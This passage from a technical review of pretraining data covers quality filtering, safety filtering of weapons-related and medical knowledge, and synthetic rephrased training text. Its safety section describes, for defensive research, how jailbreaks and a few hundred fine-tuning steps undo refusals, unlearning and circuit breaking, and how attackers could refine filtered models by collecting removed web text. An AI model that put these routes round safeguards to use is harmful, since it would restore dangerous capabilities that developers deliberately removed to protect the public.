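A sample 15 times as large thus needed about 150 times as much training before unfiltered text overtook filtered text. A developer can avoid some of this extra training by using a larger model, because the crossover then comes after fewer epochs. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text on the largest sample. Unfiltered text therefore overtakes filtered text most easily when the model is very large compared with the amount of filtered text.

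### Why junk text can be harmless

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the smallest sample. The first was random strings built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The second was additional web pages with their words shuffled, up to eight times the size of the original sample.

The smallest model did worse with either kind of junk, but the gap shrank as models grew. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with shuffled pages than without them, except at the highest dose, where its loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled text still contains some information. If "France" and "Paris" often appear on the same shuffled page, a model can learn that they are related.

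They explain the tolerance with a simple linear model. It has to learn k tasks, some useful and some junk, and its rank r limits how many independent patterns it can store. Each pattern j has a strength σ_j, which is greater if the task is more common. With the patterns in order of strength and ρ of them in total, the lowest possible error is

σ²_(r+1) + ... + σ²_ρ + noise

A model of rank r learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest. Suppose there are three patterns with squared strengths of 5, 3 and 1, and the second is junk. A model of rank 2 learns the first two and misses the useful third, but a model of rank 3 learns all three, so the junk does no harm.

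This result assumes unlimited data and tasks that can be distinguished from the input alone. It explains how junk can be harmless, but not why a model would benefit from it. The second assumption also fails at the start of a document, when the input doesn't yet show whether the words are in order. When Mohri and colleagues looked only at predictions of the first token, the benefit of the shuffled pages disappeared.

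False text that looks like reliable text should do more harm. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the right answer. On average, two to six pages per question supported it, and at most 0.23 contradicted it. This is reassuring for textbook facts, but the study didn't cover subjects where popular misconceptions are common.

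Safety filters are meant to keep a model bad at certain subjects, so a model's tolerance of low-quality data is not an argument against them. Rathi and Radford found that filtering made their models improve more slowly with compute on the removed material, as intended.

### The extrapolation to 10^30 FLOPs

Mohri and colleagues used their crossing points to estimate how much training compute the full 240-trillion-token crawl would need to beat its RefinedWeb version. They made one fit assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, as in the recent model DeepSeek V4, and another assuming four epochs. Both gave about 10^30 FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining run, 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, and they cite a forecast that the largest run will reach 10^29 FLOPs by 2030.

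Although the two fits agree on compute, they describe very different training runs. The 6ND rule gives these approximate sizes:

| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Epochs of the full crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

The first run uses about the maximum number of epochs that earlier research suggests is useful. The second would need a model too large for its training data, with fewer than six tokens per parameter. The agreement between the fits is therefore weaker support than it looks.

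The extrapolation is also very long. The full crawl is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample. On that sample, the 1-billion-parameter model's crossing took about 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than a billionth of the compute predicted for the full crawl. Both fits have R² above 0.99, but they use few points, some of which are extrapolated from loss curves that had not yet crossed.

The experiments differed from real training in several ways that could move the crossing point. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, whereas many large models are mixtures of experts. They gave all text equal weight throughout training and did no post-training. Developers often save their best text for midtraining, which may make filtering the pretraining data less useful. Developers also add synthetic text, which Mohri and colleagues think could delay the crossing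 by increasing the supply of good tokens.

Duplicates make up a larger share of the full crawl than of a small random sample. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that near-copies rose from 33% to 83% of DCLM-Baseline when it drew on 20 times as much of the crawl. The full crawl may therefore contain much less than 240 trillion tokens of distinct text. It also dates from before 2023, so it contains little of the AI-generated text that has since spread across the web, and nobody yet knows how such text would affect the result.

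The experiments also compare unfiltered text only with particular filters, so a lighter filter, or deduplication alone, might still do better than no filtering at 10^30 FLOPs.

### Repeating good text

Fang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about filtering when they compared ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with one epoch of the RefinedWeb text it came from, which is ten times larger. They found that the repeated text gave better models at several compute budgets, as long as they increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and discourages memorisation. For a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the score after ten epochs from 0.489 to 0.523. One epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text, if available, would have given 0.550.

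This fits with the results of Mohri and colleagues, who also tuned weight decay. Fang and colleagues trained on both datasets for the same amount of compute, equal to a single pass over the larger one. Mohri and colleagues trained for longer, and on their largest sample, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text only after about ten passes. Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, repeating the loosely filtered dataset a few times would work better than repeating the strictly filtered one many times.

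A developer can also repeat good pages without discarding the rest. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues reduced a 280-billion-token dataset with many duplicates to 138 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 34.1 when they sampled the dataset as it was, 40.4 when they included as many different pages as possible, each about three times, and 41.2 when they used more copies of better pages, up to five of each. Olmo 3's developers repeated pages in a similar way.

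### What strict classifiers select

Tightening a filter doesn't simply leave more and more of the best text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers trained on a small set of good examples, as DCLM's was. Such a classifier ranks a page by the ratio

p_good(x) / p_web(x)

which is how likely the page is among the good examples divided by how likely it is on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while another makes up 1% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so a strict filter keeps the second kind, even though the first is ten times as common among the good examples.

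Stricter filters generally raised the 350-million-parameter models' scores on ARC-Easy, but often made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. For two of the sets of good examples, models trained with the strictest filters had a higher loss on those examples than models trained with no filter. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such classifiers are mainly useful for removing bad text, and advise against using them to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

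The choice of measure matters when comparing the studies. Mizrahi and colleagues measured accuracy on benchmarks, which strict classifiers can improve by selecting text that resembles the tests. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, which also reflects text that benchmarks don't cover. For a developer who cares mostly about benchmark scores, strict filters may help at larger scales than the loss results suggest.

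### What holds at current budgets

For the largest current runs, the strictest filters probably leave too little text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 5 × 10^26 FLOPs is enough to train a model of 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. That would take 11 epochs of DCLM-Baseline but fewer than two of the RefinedWeb text, which Mizrahi and colleagues put at 24 trillion tokens. A smaller model trained with the same compute at 600 tokens per parameter would need nearly 60 epochs of DCLM-Baseline or about nine of RefinedWeb. Developers can add code, books, newer crawls and synthetic text, but they would still have good reason to use a looser filter and repeat the best pages.

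There is much less reason to drop basic rules like RefinedWeb's. In the example with 2 trillion parameters, the RefinedWeb text supplies about 12 tokens per parameter. On Mohri and colleagues' largest sample, the filtered text supplied only 1.3 tokens per parameter, and unfiltered text still needed ten epochs to beat it.

Strict filters still save a lot of compute in smaller runs. Mizrahi and colleagues' results suggest that a developer with 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs should keep only about the top 3 to 10% of text that has already passed the basic rules. At about 10^24 FLOPs, roughly the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, their formula gives 40%. Olmo 3's developers used a different pool and classifier but made a similar choice, keeping the top 60%.

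## Filtering to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model

Useless text does little harm to large models, so a developer with enough compute can loosen a quality filter. A safety filter, however, is meant to keep a model from learning about a particular subject, such as how to make a virus more contagious, and every relevant page that gets through undermines that goal.

### Why developers filter before training

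Most safeguards leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep it out of the model's answers. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Some researchers also use unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's parameters to suppress its knowledge of a subject. Attackers can get around these measures with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards, or by fine-tuning the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning undid such safeguards, including some designed to resist fine-tuning.

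Filtering out dangerous knowledge matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can modify such a model, and its developer can neither monitor them nor recall the copies. A company that keeps its parameters private can watch for misuse, but it would also be safer if its model had no dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak to expose.

Developers filter training data to try to prevent the model from learning a dangerous subject at all. An attacker would then have to find the missing text and teach it to the model, which should take more work than recovering knowledge the model already has.

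### Removing documents about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. They wanted the models to lack biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless material, as a stand-in for that knowledge.

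Their filter worked in stages, and the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. A Llama model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. A text search then cleared every document with fewer than two of those terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier could review the rest, using an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. Another version used the classifier only during midtraining, where it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

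Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model never sees the options together. Its answer is the option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

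On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

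However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily run it for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the filter removed text from a public web corpus, and an attacker could use a similar filter to collect it.

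The researchers also had Claude rewrite the biology documents with false information and mixed this synthetic text into the midtraining data, hoping to make the models misinformed as well as ignorant. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

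### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried six kinds of classifier, from a list of suspicious names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. They had a model write harmful and harmless test documents, and calculated an F1 score for every classifier except the list of names. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

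F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model, either alone or with Sonnet as a second step. Adding Sonnet made the filter worse, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

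They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. When only the small classifier was used for filtering, the filtered model answered 30.8% of the weapons questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary science, prose and code did not drop significantly, and results for mathematics were noisy.

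This effect is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, but the unfiltered model knew so little that the test could hardly have shown a large effect. The two teams also differed in how much good text they were willing to risk losing. O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8% of their documents, while Chen and colleagues picked a threshold that left scores on harmless tests intact. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

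### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences in each are dangerous, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much about real weapons knowledge, they used medicine as a stand-in. They wanted models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. They counted diagnosis, treatment, physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychology, public health or non-medical genetics.

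Medical tokens were spread widely across the FineWeb-Edu corpus. About 23% of documents had none, 40% were up to a tenth medical, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter would therefore have discarded a lot of useful text and still missed many medical passages.

The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They had Claude models describe each feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and pick out the ones related to medicine, about 600 of them. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it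 would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

They then distilled these labels into a 224-million-parameter classifier, using a sample of 8.2 million tokens. It reads text in both directions because a word like "virus" can be medical or computing-related, depending on the words around it. Its F1 score on web text was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model. Half of the classifier's pretraining text came from medical papers.

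Rathi and Radford tested two ways of using the labels. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical words in its context.

### Compute slowdown

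Rathi and Radford measure a filter's effect by how much training compute it wastes on the removed subject. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only C_b to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

S = C / C_b

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is proportional to the square of model size, so the square root of each slowdown gives the equivalent reduction in size. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters would, and after token removal, about as well as one of only 22 million. The latter is smaller than any model in the main experiments, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the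 unfiltered curve beyond the measured range.

The slowdown also grew with model size. Suppose that loss on medical text falls as u·C^(−p) without filtering and as v·C^(−q) with it. Setting the two losses equal gives

S = (v/u)^(1/p) × C^(1 − q/p)

Rathi and Radford found that filtering lowered the exponent as well as raising the loss by a constant factor, so the slowdown rises with compute. If q were half of p, for example, a hundred times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times as large. If only the constant factor had changed, q would equal p and the slowdown would be the same at every scale.

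Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend when they removed virology from models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They also found that the larger filtered models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. The slowdown measures how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered model trained with the same compute, so it can grow even as the filtered model's knowledge of the subject increases.

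Loss is an indirect measure of ability, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering also greatly reduced the quality of written answers to common health questions. One answer gave bullying and social media as causes of botulism, a form of food poisoning. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the decline. The main text reports a 10-fold reduction in how often answers were correct and a fourfold reduction in how often they were coherent and relevant, while a figure caption gives reductions of up to 20-fold and threefold.

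### Effects on nearby subjects and later training

Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford tested 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently harmed performance in biology less than document filtering did.

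They also measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers the models needed to match the unfiltered model, and compared this with the amount needed to undo RMU, a leading unlearning method. For the largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, loss masking took three times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many. Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size, but for every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute.

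The figure of 1.5 for document filtering is far smaller than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The experiments differed in subject, unlearning method, measure of success and filter. Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance precision and recall, while O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their search caught.

It might be hard to train a model to refuse questions about a subject it knows nothing about. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health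 questions.

Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction would not work for toxic text, which often uses ordinary words. It also allows only coarse control. Small models trained with token filtering could separate medical from non-medical text, but they were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore have trouble training such a model to refuse questions about one filtered subject but not another.

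Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start. A developer who filters only the midtraining data would probably lose most of the benefit.

### Label errors and stricter thresholds

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford flipped its labels at random. If the classifier's accuracy is a and the share of labels flipped is r, the new error rate is

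(1 − a)(1 − r) + ar

When labels are 89% accurate, flipping 5% of them raises the error rate from 11% to 14.9%. The first added errors reduced the compute slowdown the most, and further errors reduced it by less and less.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold at which it removes a token, which raises recall but lowers precision. If the filter then removes 99% of medical text and 40% of everything else, a large enough model can still learn other subjects well from what remains. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better trade-off as models grew, though it also raised the loss on non-medical text. That increase would be larger in a training run already short of good text.

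The labels don't have to be very detailed. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly less effective. Unlike document classifiers, token classifiers could also improve on labels from a weaker classifier. This would help if developers had to rely on labellers weaker than the model they were training.

Rathi and Radford found that better classifiers also made better filters when each removed 20% of the tokens. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite when they added Sonnet, but they had scored their classifiers only on synthetic documents. Rathi and Radford's training and test data included real web pages.

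### What filtering can't prevent

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Virology helps people make vaccines, and the same computer security skills can be used to fix a weakness or exploit it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes filtering as "a blunt instrument" because it produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted a second version for vetted laboratories would have to train another model. As a cheaper alternative, Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model further on the removed text and giving only trusted users access to the result.

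Roland and colleagues proposed an alternative called GRAM, which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared parameters learn from it only some of the time. The developer can then delete the module to remove most of the knowledge. In a test with 800-million-parameter models, one GRAM run gave about the same results as five separate filtered runs. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in its production models. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either filtering or GRAM to separate them.

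Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could often search without the model's help, so the model may add little danger. This is less reassuring if the model is much better than the person at understanding and combining what it finds.

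A model may also infer removed information from the text that remains. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed statements that gave a harmful effect and then named a drug that causes it, but kept ordinary warnings about side effects. A small model trained on the remaining text still named harmful drugs in 30.6% of attempts when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Removing all mentions of harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The inference is unusually easy here because a harmful answer is a side-effect warning in reverse. Working out how to make a weapon from general biology would take many more steps.

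More capable models may be better at such inferences. O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

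### How many documents may slip through

Research published in 2025 found that a nearly constant number of harmful documents can affect models of very different sizes. If so, a developer training a larger model on more text can't let more harmful documents through, so the filter must miss a smaller share of the harmful documents.

Suppose a corpus has T documents, a share h of them are harmful, and at most K may remain. The highest acceptable miss rate is

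m = K / (hT)

If 1 document in 100,000 is harmful and at most 250 may remain, the limits are as follows:

| Documents in the corpus | Harmful documents | Highest acceptable miss rate | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 100,000 | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| 10^11 | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 99.975% |

If documents average about 1,000 tokens, the smaller corpus would have 10 trillion tokens, a realistic size for a current training run, and the larger would have 100 trillion.

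Even checking that a filter was this good would be hard. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.025%, a developer would have to run the filter on about 12,000 known harmful documents without missing any. If 1 document in 100,000 is harmful, finding that many by random sampling would mean reading about 1.2 billion documents. Models could write harmful test documents instead, but Chen and colleagues' results with Sonnet suggest that a filter that does well on synthetic documents may not do as well on real ones.

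Imperfect labelling can be a serious problem for filtering. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, half the data had no labels, and the filter treated the unlabelled half as safe. GRAM removed the target subjects far more effectively than filtering did, because its modules could also learn from unlabelled text.

This is consistent with the finding that filtering a whole subject becomes more effective with scale. That finding compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, while the miss-rate calculation counts the harmful documents left in the corpus. With a constant miss rate of 0.25%, growing the corpus from 10^10 to 10^11 documents raises the number of missed documents from 250 to 2,500. But an unfiltered model would train on 1,000,000 harmful documents instead of 100,000, so the gap in harmful knowledge between the two models can widen even though the filtered model also trains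 on more harmful text.

Whether the share of documents removed or the number left matters more depends on the danger. Practising medicine takes knowledge from a huge number of documents, so removing most of them greatly weakens a model's medical ability even if thousands remain. A specific technique for making a weapon might appear in only a few. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well on precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data. For the same reason, a few missed documents could be enough to teach a model that knowledge. Tests of broad knowledge, such as medical exams, might not reveal this failure.

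### What developers report doing

Rathi and Radford wrote in 2026 that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result.

Reflection, an American company that releases open-weight models, describes its filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed duplicates, partly to reduce memorisation, along with sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information. It plans to filter future training data for individual kinds of harm.

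Beam's handling of dangerous requests therefore depends mainly on post-training. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Because the weights are public, users could try to remove these safeguards by fine-tuning. Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons, meaning that it does not expect Beam to add materially to the threat from comparable open models.

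The filters for JoyAI-LLM Flash and Apertus also target broad categories, such as toxic text. Anthropic has published experiments on filtering out weapons information, and its researchers have suggested removing text that could teach a model to deceive or sabotage.

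## How synthetic training text is made and what it costs

When filtering leaves too little text, developers can have a model, called the generator, write more. The generator can write from what it learned in training or rework existing pages, and reworking has become the more common approach.

### Writing from scratch

Early projects used strong models to write textbooks, exercises and stories. Microsoft trained Phi-1 (2023), a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks. According to *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture by the Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026), Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and rivalled models ten times its size.

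Cosmopedia is an open dataset made in a similar way. Its developers took a fixed set of topics, built prompts from web text, and had the open model Mixtral-8x7B write a textbook passage, blog post or story for each prompt. This produced over 39 million documents, and the second version has about 27 billion tokens. The generator supplies most of the content in such text, including the mistakes, and somebody has to think of enough topics to fill a corpus. Tramel argues that this method can't supply the trillions of tokens large models need.

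*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) found that simple summaries of web pages worked about as well as Cosmopedia. Much of the benefit of this kind of text may therefore come from packing more information into each token rather than from the generator's own knowledge. A model can also do this with facts from an existing page.

### Rephrasing web pages

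A generator that rephrases a page takes its facts from the source, so it needs much less stored knowledge. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) called their version of this method WRAP. They prompted an existing chat model to paraphrase pages from the C4 corpus in a particular style, such as that of Wikipedia or a question-and-answer format. Training on the paraphrases together with the original pages was about three times faster than training on the originals alone.

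Nvidia used five prompts to generate synthetic text for Nemotron-CC. One produces up to eight questions with answers, in forms such as yes/no, multiple choice and comparison. For the page about pruning apple trees, one question might be which month to prune in. The other prompts produce a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, a condensed version, a textbook-like passage and a list of facts. Some of these include an instruction not to add information. About 1.5 trillion of the corpus's 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens come from pages that Nvidia's classifiers had rated highly.

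The developers of REWIRE instead wanted to rescue mediocre pages that a filter would discard. Their prompt presents each page as a rough draft. The generator, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, identifies the draft's purpose, plans improvements as an expert would, and writes a better version. The developers can drop the plan afterwards, but they still pay for the compute to generate it.

DatologyAI's method, BeyondWeb, combines several kinds of rewriting, including changing a text's format or style and restructuring it to be denser. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy reached after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. Some of this 7.7-fold gain probably came from better sources, because DatologyAI rephrased selected high-quality pages. The gain over the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC was 2.7-fold.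 The results are hard to check because DatologyAI, which sells data curation, has not released the dataset.

### Comparing formats

These projects used different models and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to test many methods under the same conditions. In each experiment, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model, the student, on 21 billion tokens. Usually half of these were synthetic and half came from FineWeb pages with an educational score of 4 or 5. They made the synthetic text by rephrasing pages from the same set with the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

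They also wrote four prompts of their own, which turn a page into a maths word problem with a worked solution, a table with a question about it, a list of frequently asked questions, or a step-by-step tutorial. These are the average scores on 12 tests:

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 |
| Tables | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers (Nemotron-CC prompt) | 14.58 |
| Frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
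| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM alone, with no synthetic text | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrites (REWIRE prompt) | 13.72 |
| Condensed versions (Nemotron-CC prompt) | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases (Nemotron-CC prompt) | 13.14 |
| Lists of facts (Nemotron-CC prompt) | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| High-scoring FineWeb pages alone | 11.82 |
| Textbook-like passages (Nemotron-CC prompt) | 11.81 |

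Repeated runs with different random seeds had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49, so small gaps in the table could be due to chance. DCLM is the best web corpus Niklaus and colleagues tested, but the high-scoring FineWeb pages are the fairer comparison, since they make up the other half of every mix. All but one of the formats beat those pages. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the continuation and summary prompts to BeyondWeb, but DatologyAI used both as simple baselines, so these results are weak evidence about BeyondWeb itself.

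The maths format's biggest gain was on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, where the score rose from 42.56 with DCLM to 53.81. This gain accounts for about 0.9 of the format's 1.54-point lead. On the common-sense test HellaSwag, the score fell from 9.25 to 7.68. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may come from training text that resembles the tests.

Student models trained only on synthetic text scored lower than those also trained on ordinary web text for all four new formats, although the difference was very small for maths problems (15.20 compared with 15.31). For tutorials, the score was 12.32 without web text and 14.30 with it. With a better generator, the average rose from 15.1 with 10% synthetic text to about 16.8 with 60 to 80%.

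Rephrasing also worked on poor pages. A mix of FineWeb's best pages and tutorials made from its lowest-scoring pages scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for the best pages alone. Developers may therefore get some value from pages that a quality filter would throw away.

### The size of the generator

REWIRE's developers believed that good rewriting needed a large model. To test this, Niklaus and colleagues used the maths prompt with five sizes of Gemma 3 and trained students of several sizes on the results:

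| Generator's parameters | Score of 1.2-billion-parameter student | Score of 6.2-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator was clearly too weak, but generators above 1 billion parameters gave no consistent gain. Larger generators did help with some other prompts. REWIRE's complicated instructions worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model than with a 1-billion-parameter one (14.58 compared with 13.73), and the 12-billion-parameter model produced better continuations of good pages. DatologyAI also found only marginal gains from rephrasers above 3 billion parameters.

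### Template collapse

The generating model's family mattered more than its size. Averaged over the four new formats, students trained on text from SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 16.55, while those trained on text from a Qwen 3 model of the same size scored 14.49.

Qwen 3 followed the instructions much better than SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from the maths prompt, all of Qwen 3's had a separate problem and solution, while 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. In a larger sample, 23% of SmolLM2's outputs contained no digits, and 57.3% of its equations were correct, compared with 78.9% for Qwen 3. From a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, SmolLM2 wrote a question about who Williams was and a short biography as the "solution".

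Niklaus and colleagues blame template collapse, in which a generator follows a format so rigidly that its outputs become repetitive and the student model learns less from each one. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same ten characters, and there were only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 in SmolLM2's outputs.

Repetitive openings can't be the whole explanation, however. Gemma 3's outputs had 1,857 different openings, almost as many as SmolLM2's, but students trained on them averaged only 14.72. Falcon 3's outputs had only 476, yet students trained on them averaged 15.54, the second-best score. Across the experiments, rigid formatting correlated only weakly with students' scores, at −0.29. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, which may have helped. The model that followed the prompt best was still not the best generator in these experiments.

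### Long documents made from several rewrites

Developers who rephrase the same page many times usually shuffle the versions among other documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, instead joined the versions of each page into one long document, or megadoc. They started with 164,000 web pages, about 200 million tokens, and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times.

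In the simpler version, the researchers put all the rewrites of a page one after another, followed by the original. This worked slightly better than putting the original first. They suspect that a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed page from looser paraphrases than from the reverse. The other version keeps the original page but splits it into equal pieces. At each split, the researchers insert a rationale, written by the generator, that leads from the text so far to what follows.

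Researchers trained 300-million-parameter models and measured their loss on ordinary web pages. With 32 shuffled rewrites per page, the model did as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining the rewrites raised this figure to 1.64, and inserting rationales raised it to 1.80.

### Training a rephraser with rewards

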